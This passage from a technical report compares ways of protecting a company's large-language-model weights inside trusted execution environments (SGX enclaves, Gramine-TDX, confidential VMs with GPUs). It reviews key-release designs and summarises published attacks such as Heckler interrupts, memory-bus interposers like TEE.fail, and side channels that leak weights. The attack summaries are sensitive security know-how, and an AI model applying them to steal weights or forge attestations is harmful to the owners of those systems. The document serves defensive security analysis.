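The design also limits what an attacker gains by taking over the inference server with a crafted request, because that server never holds the weights in plaintext. The signatures prevent an attacker who controls the server from sending the accelerator a program that copies the weights out.

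Anthropic's loader does not yet run in a confidential VM in the SEV-SNP or TDX sense. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that methods for sharing encrypted host memory with accelerators were not well established, so it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. A company that does not trust its cloud provider would gain much less from this arrangement. Anthropic also called the work an early sketch and did not promise a product.

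A service could also limit how much data a server with plaintext weights may send out. If the limit were 1 MB per second, an attacker who used all of it would still need about 39 hours to copy the company's 140 GB of weights. Such a limit works with any kind of TEE.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, notes that treating a whole virtual machine as the TEE makes it simple to attach an accelerator but exposes the operating system and its services to attack. It suggests that a leaner TEE could avoid this. It also cites the RAND Corporation's security levels for model weights. For the top two levels, which are meant to withstand state-backed thieves, RAND asks for protection against physical attacks, encryption keys that the TEE generates and keeps, and audited and signed code.

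NVIDIA's design for proprietary models comes closest to the running example. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model's owner supplies a signed container and encrypted weights, and somebody else runs them on confidential GPUs. The server receives the decryption key only after attestation, so the operator can start, stop and monitor the server without being able to read the model. Cohere, an AI developer, also runs a service in confidential VMs. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes how an Intel service checks the attestation so that customers can verify the server before sending it data.

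### Smaller guests and stricter defaults

The companies that chose confidential VMs removed much of what an ordinary guest contains. Microsoft's image has an operating system, the GPU driver and the few programs needed to run containers. Edgeless Systems built its own minimal Linux for Continuum. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists a hardened kernel and a "distroless" image, which omits the usual programs of a Linux distribution.

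Microsoft and NVIDIA both verify the disk with dm-verity, and Microsoft's key server checks the root hash before releasing a key. That protects the files but does not determine which containers the operator may start.

*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) criticises Confidential Containers, saying that its attestation covers the guest's kernel and system files but not the container images or their settings. A customer could then confirm that a trusted Linux kernel was running but would not know which program ran on it. The paper promotes a rival system, so its description may be ungenerous.

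Microsoft uses a container execution policy to restrict what Kubernetes can do inside the guest. The policy lists the permitted containers and each one's command, environment variables, file mounts and privileges. The measurements cover the policy, and software inside the guest rejects any instruction from Kubernetes that does not match it. The policy is the nearest equivalent to a Gramine manifest, though it describes whole containers and someone still has to write it.

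| Risk | Gramine manifest | Trimmed confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| The operator changes a file | Gramine checks listed files and refuses unlisted ones | The kernel checks every block of a verified disk |
| The operator starts another program | The manifest fixes the program and its arguments | A container policy can do this, as at Microsoft |
| Someone logs in | No login service unless the user adds one | The builder has to leave the login service out |
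| The server sends secrets elsewhere | The program controls its own connections | A proxy can restrict traffic, as at Microsoft and Edgeless Systems |

Drean argues that the usual confidential VM is a poor fit for services that promise privacy, because the company that runs the application can log in and read users' data. The trimmed services leave out remote login, which restores some of what the manifest provided by default. In the last row of the table, they go further than a manifest does.

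These services also use a separate component to release keys. Edgeless Systems runs an attestation service in its own confidential VM and gives it a manifest of acceptable measurements. A server receives the secrets for decrypting prompts only if its measurements match the manifest. MarbleRun had already done something similar for groups of enclaves, so this part of the design did not depend on the type of TEE.

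Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the keys that protect weights:

- **The cloud provider's key service** is the most convenient, but a thief who takes over the company's administrator account could change its rules and decrypt the weights.
- **A machine that the company controls** avoids that danger, but the company has to secure the machine and write the code that checks attestations.
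- **A service inside the TEE** never lets the key out, which the top two RAND levels effectively require, but it is difficult to build because the key has to survive restarts.

The company must also revoke its approval of old software versions. If it fixes a flaw in its inference server but its key server still accepts the old measurement, the operator could start the old version, pass attestation with it, and use the flaw to steal the weights. A full Ubuntu image needs updates more often than a small one, so the company has more old measurements to retire.

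Frequent updates are harder still for a service with many customers, because the customers cannot all approve each new version in advance. Microsoft plans to record every image and policy in a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, and to release keys only to versions in that ledger. Auditors could then find a bad version, though possibly after it had run. Some OpenAI models use inference code that outsiders cannot inspect, so Microsoft would have to rely on the sandbox's limits on network and disk access.

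Independent checks of these systems are rare, but two consultants from zkSecurity audited parts of dstack and its guest image in May and June 2025. They reported that Phala addressed their findings quickly.

### AI software that stayed with SGX

Enclaves continued to serve smaller models. Mithril Security built BlindAI, an open-source inference server for SGX that protects both the model and the user's data. Lauverjat's *BlindAI* presents the results of an independent security audit. Ecosyste.ms dates the project to February 2022, and its developers were still changing the code in March 2024.

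Scaleout, another software company, published a small server that runs an encrypted TensorFlow Lite model under Gramine. TensorFlow Lite is a format for models that run on phones and other small devices. The project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms give one Gramine command to test the server outside an enclave and another to start it in SGX. For a program this simple, lift-and-shift works much as Gramine's developers intended.

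iExec, a marketplace for computing power, describes SGX as its current production technology for lightweight applications and TDX as its future technology for memory-intensive work. The distinction isn't specific to AI, but it would put the company's 70-billion-parameter model on TDX.

The most prominent SGX services that Edgeless Systems described in 2022 were Germany's electronic prescription system and the messaging service Signal, neither of which is an AI service. The prescription system used SGX to protect patients' data, and Signal used it to find which of a user's contacts had accounts without learning the contacts. Both tasks involve looking up or comparing protected records, which does not require a GPU.

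An enclave can also assist a confidential VM. A discussion on the forum of Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, proposes running a small SGX enclave beside a TDX guest to "seal" the guest's data, meaning to encrypt it so the guest can recover it after a crash. The company could use such an enclave to keep the key to its weights between restarts, while the weights stay in the virtual machine and the GPU.

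## The attack record and the value of a small trusted base

Model weights stay secret only if all the software that can reach them is free of exploitable flaws. A small trusted computing base helps because it has fewer lines of code that could contain such a flaw. If, for illustration, one line in every 100,000 had a flaw that a malicious host could use, a Linux guest kernel of 2.3 million lines would have about 23 such flaws, while the 57,000 lines of Gramine-TDX would probably have one or none.

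Linux is also too large to audit fully or prove mathematically correct. According to Kuvaiskii and colleagues, its source code has more than 20 million lines and 15,000 configuration options. Developers instead switch off features, search the code with automatic tools, and fuzz it by feeding it malformed input to trigger failures. The tools miss some flaws and raise false alarms, and a fuzzing run that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the code is secure. A small team could read all of Gramine-TDX's code. Gramine-TDX also has only one configuration, so its developers test the same version that customers run.

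This argument depends on the assumptions that flaws occur at a similar rate in all code and that an attacker can reach them. Neither assumption fits the attack record very well, although one famous attack supports the case for the small kernel.

### Heckler

*Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) broke into confidential VMs by sending them interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and run a piece of kernel code. The hypervisor has to deliver interrupts because a guest needs them to learn, for example, that a packet has arrived. Linux reserves one interrupt number for system calls from old 32-bit programs. When a malicious host sent that interrupt, the guest kernel treated it as a system call from whatever program was running. The kernel carried out the call and overwrote one of the program's own values with the result, and the program continued with the wrong value.

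With well-timed interrupts, the researchers made the login service OpenSSH accept a wrong password and got past sudo, the command that grants administrator rights. Both attacks worked on SEV-SNP and TDX and gave the hypervisor full control of the guest. An operator could then copy the company's weights out of memory. Attestation would not reveal the attack, because the guest would have booted the software the company approved.

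Schlüter and colleagues also tried all 256 interrupt numbers on each platform. On SEV-SNP, all of them reached the guest, and 12 affected running programs. TDX hardware blocked nearly all the low numbers, and only the system-call interrupt had a noticeable effect. The researchers told Intel and AMD in September 2023, and a Linux patch blocked the system-call attack on both platforms. In March 2024, the other interrupts were still a problem on AMD.

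Gramine-TDX has no support for 32-bit programs and ignores the interrupt that Heckler used. It accepts only two hardware interrupts, one from the timer and one for devices. When the device interrupt arrives, Gramine-TDX checks the device queues to confirm there is something to handle. Kuvaiskii and colleagues point out that Heckler used only one of the hundreds of places where Linux takes input from the host, and they expect similar attacks through others. Misono and colleagues list one, WeSee, in which the host triggers a different handler in an AMD guest.

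But Gramine-TDX escaped Heckler because it lacked support for 32-bit programs, and engineers can build a kernel as large as Linux without that support too. The trimmed guests that Microsoft and others use also leave out remote login, so an attacker would have no OpenSSH to target, although the interrupts could still corrupt other programs on an unpatched kernel.

### Where the reported flaws were

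Misono and colleagues measured the trusted code in confidential VMs and collected its known vulnerabilities for a study presented at SIGMETRICS 2025. A Linux 6.8 guest kernel had about 2.3 million lines on both TDX and SEV-SNP. On TDX, the guest firmware added 764,000 lines and the TDX module 45,000, for a total of about 3.1 million. On SEV-SNP, the guest firmware added 206,000 lines and the secure processor's firmware 29,000, for a total of about 2.5 million.

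They then searched a public database of vulnerabilities, known as CVEs, for the terms SEV, SNP and TDX. The search found 58 up to June 2024, and in 47 of them the host could attack a guest. Thirteen of the 47 affected only AMD's older SEV and SEV-ES. The other 34 divide as follows:

| Source of the flaw | SEV-SNP | TDX | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Firmware | 17 | 5 | 22 |
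| Hardware | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Design of the TEE | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Misono and colleagues counted a flaw as a firmware flaw if a firmware update fixed it. AMD's secure-processor firmware and the TDX module together had one reported flaw for every 3,400 of their roughly 74,000 lines of code, while the kernel had one for every 580,000 lines. At the firmware's rate, the search would have found nearly 700 flaws in the kernel.

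The comparison understates the flaws in Linux. A search for "TDX" finds flaws in the TDX module but misses an ordinary bug in a network driver, even if a malicious host could exploit it. The table counts Heckler as a design flaw, although a kernel patch blocked its main route of attack. Researchers may also have looked harder at the firmware, since a flaw there affects every guest on the machine.

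Even with these corrections, a program's size is a poor guide to how many flaws it has. The firmware is small, but it constantly handles requests from the untrusted host, and faulty input checks caused 22 of the 58 vulnerabilities. Replacing Linux with Gramine-TDX would have avoided none of the five TDX firmware flaws, because Gramine-TDX relies on the same TDX module.

Nobody seems to have measured how well Linux guests withstand a hostile host in 2026. In July 2024, Kuvaiskii and colleagues wrote that mainline Linux still lacked comprehensive hardening for TDX, though developers were closing some attack routes. Misono and colleagues explain that hardening takes extensive manual analysis and special tools, which makes the changes hard to get accepted into the mainline kernel. Intel's guidelines describe how a guest should check what the host sends it, but a company that rents a confidential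 VM cannot easily tell how closely the VM's kernel follows them.

### Flaws in the library operating systems

A library OS also has to take input from the host. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems*, tested four systems that run unmodified containers in a TEE. Three of them, Gramine 1.5, Occlum 0.30 and Mystikos 0.13, are library OSes for SGX. The fourth, Confidential Containers 0.11, uses virtual machines, and they tested it on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

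The TBouncer tool has one half inside the TEE and the other on the host. The inner half makes system calls taken from the Linux Test Project, a collection of tests for the Linux kernel. The outer half records what reaches the host, compares it with what the inner half sent, and returns false answers to see whether the system inside the TEE rejects them. For Confidential Containers, it also puts malicious data in the bounce buffer that the guest shares with its virtual devices.

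Liu's team ran the tool for two hours on each library OS and 24 hours on Confidential Containers, and in both cases findings had levelled off by about halfway. The tests covered all 169 of Gramine's system calls, 158 of Occlum's 163 and 179 of Mystikos's 203. They also covered 248 calls in Confidential Containers and all five of its virtual devices. Liu and colleagues reported twelve new bugs and three CVEs:

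| System | New bugs | CVEs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlum | 8 | 1 | System calls that return wrong results; replay of unfinished files |
| Mystikos | 2 | 0 | Crashes when memory runs out; unencrypted files on the host |
| Gramine | 1 | 1 | Locks between processes that the host can tamper with; replay of unfinished files |
| Confidential Containers | 1 | 1 | Storage that the guest does not verify; a missing length check in a network driver |

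Library OSes therefore account for eleven of the twelve bugs and two of the three CVEs. Occlum's high count is probably misleading. Most of its bugs are system calls that behave differently from those of Linux, such as one that grants write access to a file the program opened as read-only. Tests written for Linux are good at finding such differences, and Confidential Containers was bound to do well on them because it passes its calls to a real Linux kernel. Liu and colleagues also mostly describe what an attacker might do with the Occlum bugs, without showing that the host could steal a secret through them.

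Occlum is written in Rust, and its bugs show the language's limits, because a compiler cannot detect that a system call should have refused a request.

The CVEs for Gramine and Occlum concern encrypted files that a program writes. Gramine caches parts of such a file inside the enclave. When the cache fills up, Gramine writes an unfinished version to disk, which the host can save and later present as the complete file. For example, a host could supply a database's configuration file that stops before the line requiring a password. Intel released a patch that allows a larger cache, which makes unfinished versions rarer. Liu and colleagues consider this inadequate because the host can still replay any that reach the disk.

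This attack would not expose the company's weights directly, because the server only reads the weights file. It could matter for a file that the server writes to, such as a record of which users have access. The researchers used an older version of Gramine than the 1.7 that Chrapek and colleagues used for Llama 2. Developers have since fixed, mitigated or at least discussed the reported problems.

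One flaw in Confidential Containers is closer to the company's problem. The guest did not check the storage that the host attached, so a host could have an encrypted container image decrypted where the host could read it. If the image contained the weights, the operator would get them too. Liu and colleagues also warn that the host can use ordinary Kubernetes commands to run programs inside the guest or read its logs. A container policy like Microsoft's is meant to prevent such access.

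The other flaw was in Linux. The guest's network driver did not check a length supplied by the virtual device, so a malicious host could make the driver access memory beyond the end of its buffer. Gramine-TDX has no such network driver, but its own simpler drivers also have to check lengths.

### Side channels and the weights

Some attacks need no bug in the guest's kernel or library OS. The host manages an SGX enclave's memory, so it can watch which pages the enclave uses, as Haven's designers noted in 2014. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovers a neural network's weights from a partial record of the memory accesses that machine-learning code makes in a TEE. Some implementations of activation functions, the simple calculations between a network's layers, read different memory locations depending on their input, so the accesses reveal something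 about that input.

Older attacks that copied a model from its answers needed about 100 queries per parameter, even for simple networks. At that rate, copying 70 billion weights would take 7 trillion queries. The attack on activation functions needs fewer because the attacker also learns what happens inside the network. Using it on a whole language model would probably still be much harder than on a small network, but a smaller library OS would not prevent it, because the leak is in the machine-learning library, which every one of these deployments has to include.

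The usual remedy is to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secret data. Developers of cryptographic libraries have done this for years. The researchers note that machine-learning libraries have received much less attention, even though model weights can now be as valuable as cryptographic keys.

Processor flaws have affected all three TEEs. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists Downfall, which affected SGX in 2023, and describes CacheWarp, from the same year, as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. TDXdown affected TDX in 2024. In February 2025 Google reported that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor. An attacker could load malicious microcode beneath an SEV-SNP guest, however small the guest was.

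HyperTheft, which Unmitigated Risk dates to 2024, extracted a model's weights through a ciphertext side channel. Current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone who can see the ciphertext can tell when a value changes or repeats, even though they cannot read it directly. TDX hides ciphertext from the host's software by returning zeros, and AMD added a similar feature, Ciphertext Hiding, for its Zen 5 processors.

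A confidential GPU reduces what such an observer can see. The weights pass through the CPU's memory while the model loads, but the GPU then does most of the calculations in its own memory, which the host cannot read. On a CPU-only server, the weights and the results of each calculation stay in ordinary memory chips while the service runs.

### Tapping the memory bus

Hiding ciphertext from software does not stop someone who can tap the connection between the processor and its memory. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot:

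| Attack | Memory | TEEs reached | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Records encrypted traffic |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX and SEV-SNP | Redirects memory accesses |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Records encrypted traffic |

Intel attributes WireTap, the attack that led Phala to shut down its SGX machines, to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. They matched recorded ciphertext to the limited range of values it could represent. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses a device that makes two addresses lead to the same memory. This let them read and change SGX-protected data. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* reports that Battering RAM also worked on SEV-SNP.

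According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the two DDR4 attacks were specific to third-generation Xeon servers, so newer machines seemed safer for a few weeks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) then described how the Georgia Tech and Purdue group had extended its method to DDR5. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this type of attack. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a malicious cloud operator has both.

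Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies an up-to-date Intel server's attestations. SGX and TDX rely on the same Intel enclave for this key, so the attack defeated both. With the key, they could sign a false statement that any program was running in a genuine TEE. The statement would have a valid signature and the expected measurement, so the company's key server would send back the decryption key for the weights. The attacker could then decrypt all 140 GB on an ordinary machine. The size of the trusted computing base would make no difference, because the attacker would not be using a TEE.

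The TEE.fail researchers extracted a signing key from the cryptographic library OpenSSL in an AMD SEV-SNP guest, even with Ciphertext Hiding enabled. Unmitigated Risk states that the attack also obtained AMD's attestation keys, but the researchers' summary does not include this claim.

A confidential GPU did not protect workloads either. Using software built on dstack, the system that Phala uses for its AI service, Chuang and colleagues passed off the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own machine's. They ran workloads with no TEE protection while the checks still passed. Phala relies on the virtual machine's attestation to know that a trustworthy program checked the GPU, so forging that attestation also undermines the GPU's.

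Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as outside what their TEEs protect against. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly this kind of access. That objection is right for a company that distrusts the data centre's owner or staff. The attacks matter much less to a company that mainly fears hackers breaking into the host over the internet, as long as the building is secure and no one has already extracted from another server a key that the company's own key server would accept.

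According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the problem in existing processors with a microcode update. The ciphertext repeats because of the redesign that raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Without that redesign, the company's model would not fit in an enclave. For now, the researchers suggest that customers verify where a server is, or accept attestations only from particular processors in places they trust. The company could add a list of trusted processors to its key server, but it would then have to trust whoever guards the building that houses them.

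### Who could leak the weights in each deployment

The three deployments differ in which software could leak the weights. All three exclude the host kernel and hypervisor from the trusted base, so the table lists only the trusted components.

| Component | Gramine in SGX, on the processor | Linux confidential VM with a GPU | Gramine-TDX, on the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Python, PyTorch and the inference server | Same | Same |
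| Code that handles system calls | Gramine | Linux, 2.3 million lines | Gramine-TDX, 57,000 lines |
| Other programs | Only those that the manifest allows | Any service with administrator rights | Only those that the manifest allows |
| Guest firmware | None | 206,000 lines on AMD, 764,000 on Intel | TD-Shim |
| Manufacturer's code | Processor microcode | Microcode, plus AMD's secure-processor firmware or the TDX module | Microcode and the TDX module |
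| GPU code | None | NVIDIA's driver, CUDA and the GPU's firmware | None |

Some of these components do not normally handle the weights but could take control of one that does. The guest firmware, for example, runs before the kernel and could load a modified one. On Azure, Microsoft's paravisor also belongs in the middle column. The Intel enclaves that sign attestations cannot read the weights, but anyone who steals their signing keys can trick the company into releasing the key that decrypts the weights. Running the server in an enclave inside the virtual machine would remove the guest kernel from the list, but only if the server does not use a GPU.

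The list for the GPU deployment is by far the longest, and the table cannot show its full size, because parts of CUDA are closed source. Neither Misono and colleagues nor Kuvaiskii and colleagues counted the lines in Python, PyTorch or an inference server. The total would depend on which versions and optional parts the company installed. If the application has *A* million lines, however, the Linux kernel's share of the two together is

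2.3 ÷ (*A* + 2.3)

The table applies this to three assumed sizes. It leaves out firmware and GPU code.

| Assumed size of the application | Total with Linux | Linux's share | Total with Gramine-TDX | Reduction from replacing Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million lines | 3.3 million | 70% | 1.06 million | 68% |
| 3 million lines | 5.3 million | 43% | 3.06 million | 42% |
| 10 million lines | 12.3 million | 19% | 10.06 million | 18% |

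The guest kernel makes up most of the code only if the application has fewer than 2.3 million lines. PyTorch and the libraries it loads may well exceed that. Replacing Linux would then still remove a lot of code, but the company would still be trusting millions of lines in any of the three deployments.

The table also treats every line of code as equally dangerous, although some code is exposed to more attackers. Anyone with an account can attack the inference server with a crafted prompt, but only the operator or someone who has broken into the host can send the kernel false interrupts or device data.

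### Exposed code and total size

Defenders of Linux guests can argue that total size is the wrong measure, because a malicious host can attack only the code that handles its input. The TDX build of Linux has 36 times as many lines of code as Gramine-TDX, but only about six times as many places where it reads data from the host. The vulnerability counts support this argument, since most of the reported flaws were in the small firmware that deals directly with the host.

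But a large kernel also makes exposure hard to measure. Kuvaiskii and colleagues could list every way the host can influence Gramine-TDX. They wrote that a similar list for Linux was infeasible because it would require tracing each input through the whole code base. For Linux they had only an automatic tool's estimate. Before Heckler, few people would have thought of support for old 32-bit programs as code the host could reach.

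The total size of the trusted base also matters once an attacker has taken over a service inside the guest, such as logging, because a flaw in any of the kernel's hundreds of system calls might then give the attacker access to the weights. The company can avoid most of this danger by running only the inference server and its dependencies in the guest.

Adding a GPU exposes still more of the guest. NVIDIA's driver exchanges messages with the GPU through shared memory, and Gu and colleagues found that much of the bookkeeping data around those messages was in plaintext. The driver therefore has to handle data that a malicious host could change. The published counts of input points cover only the kernels, so they do not measure how much of the driver's code such a host could reach.
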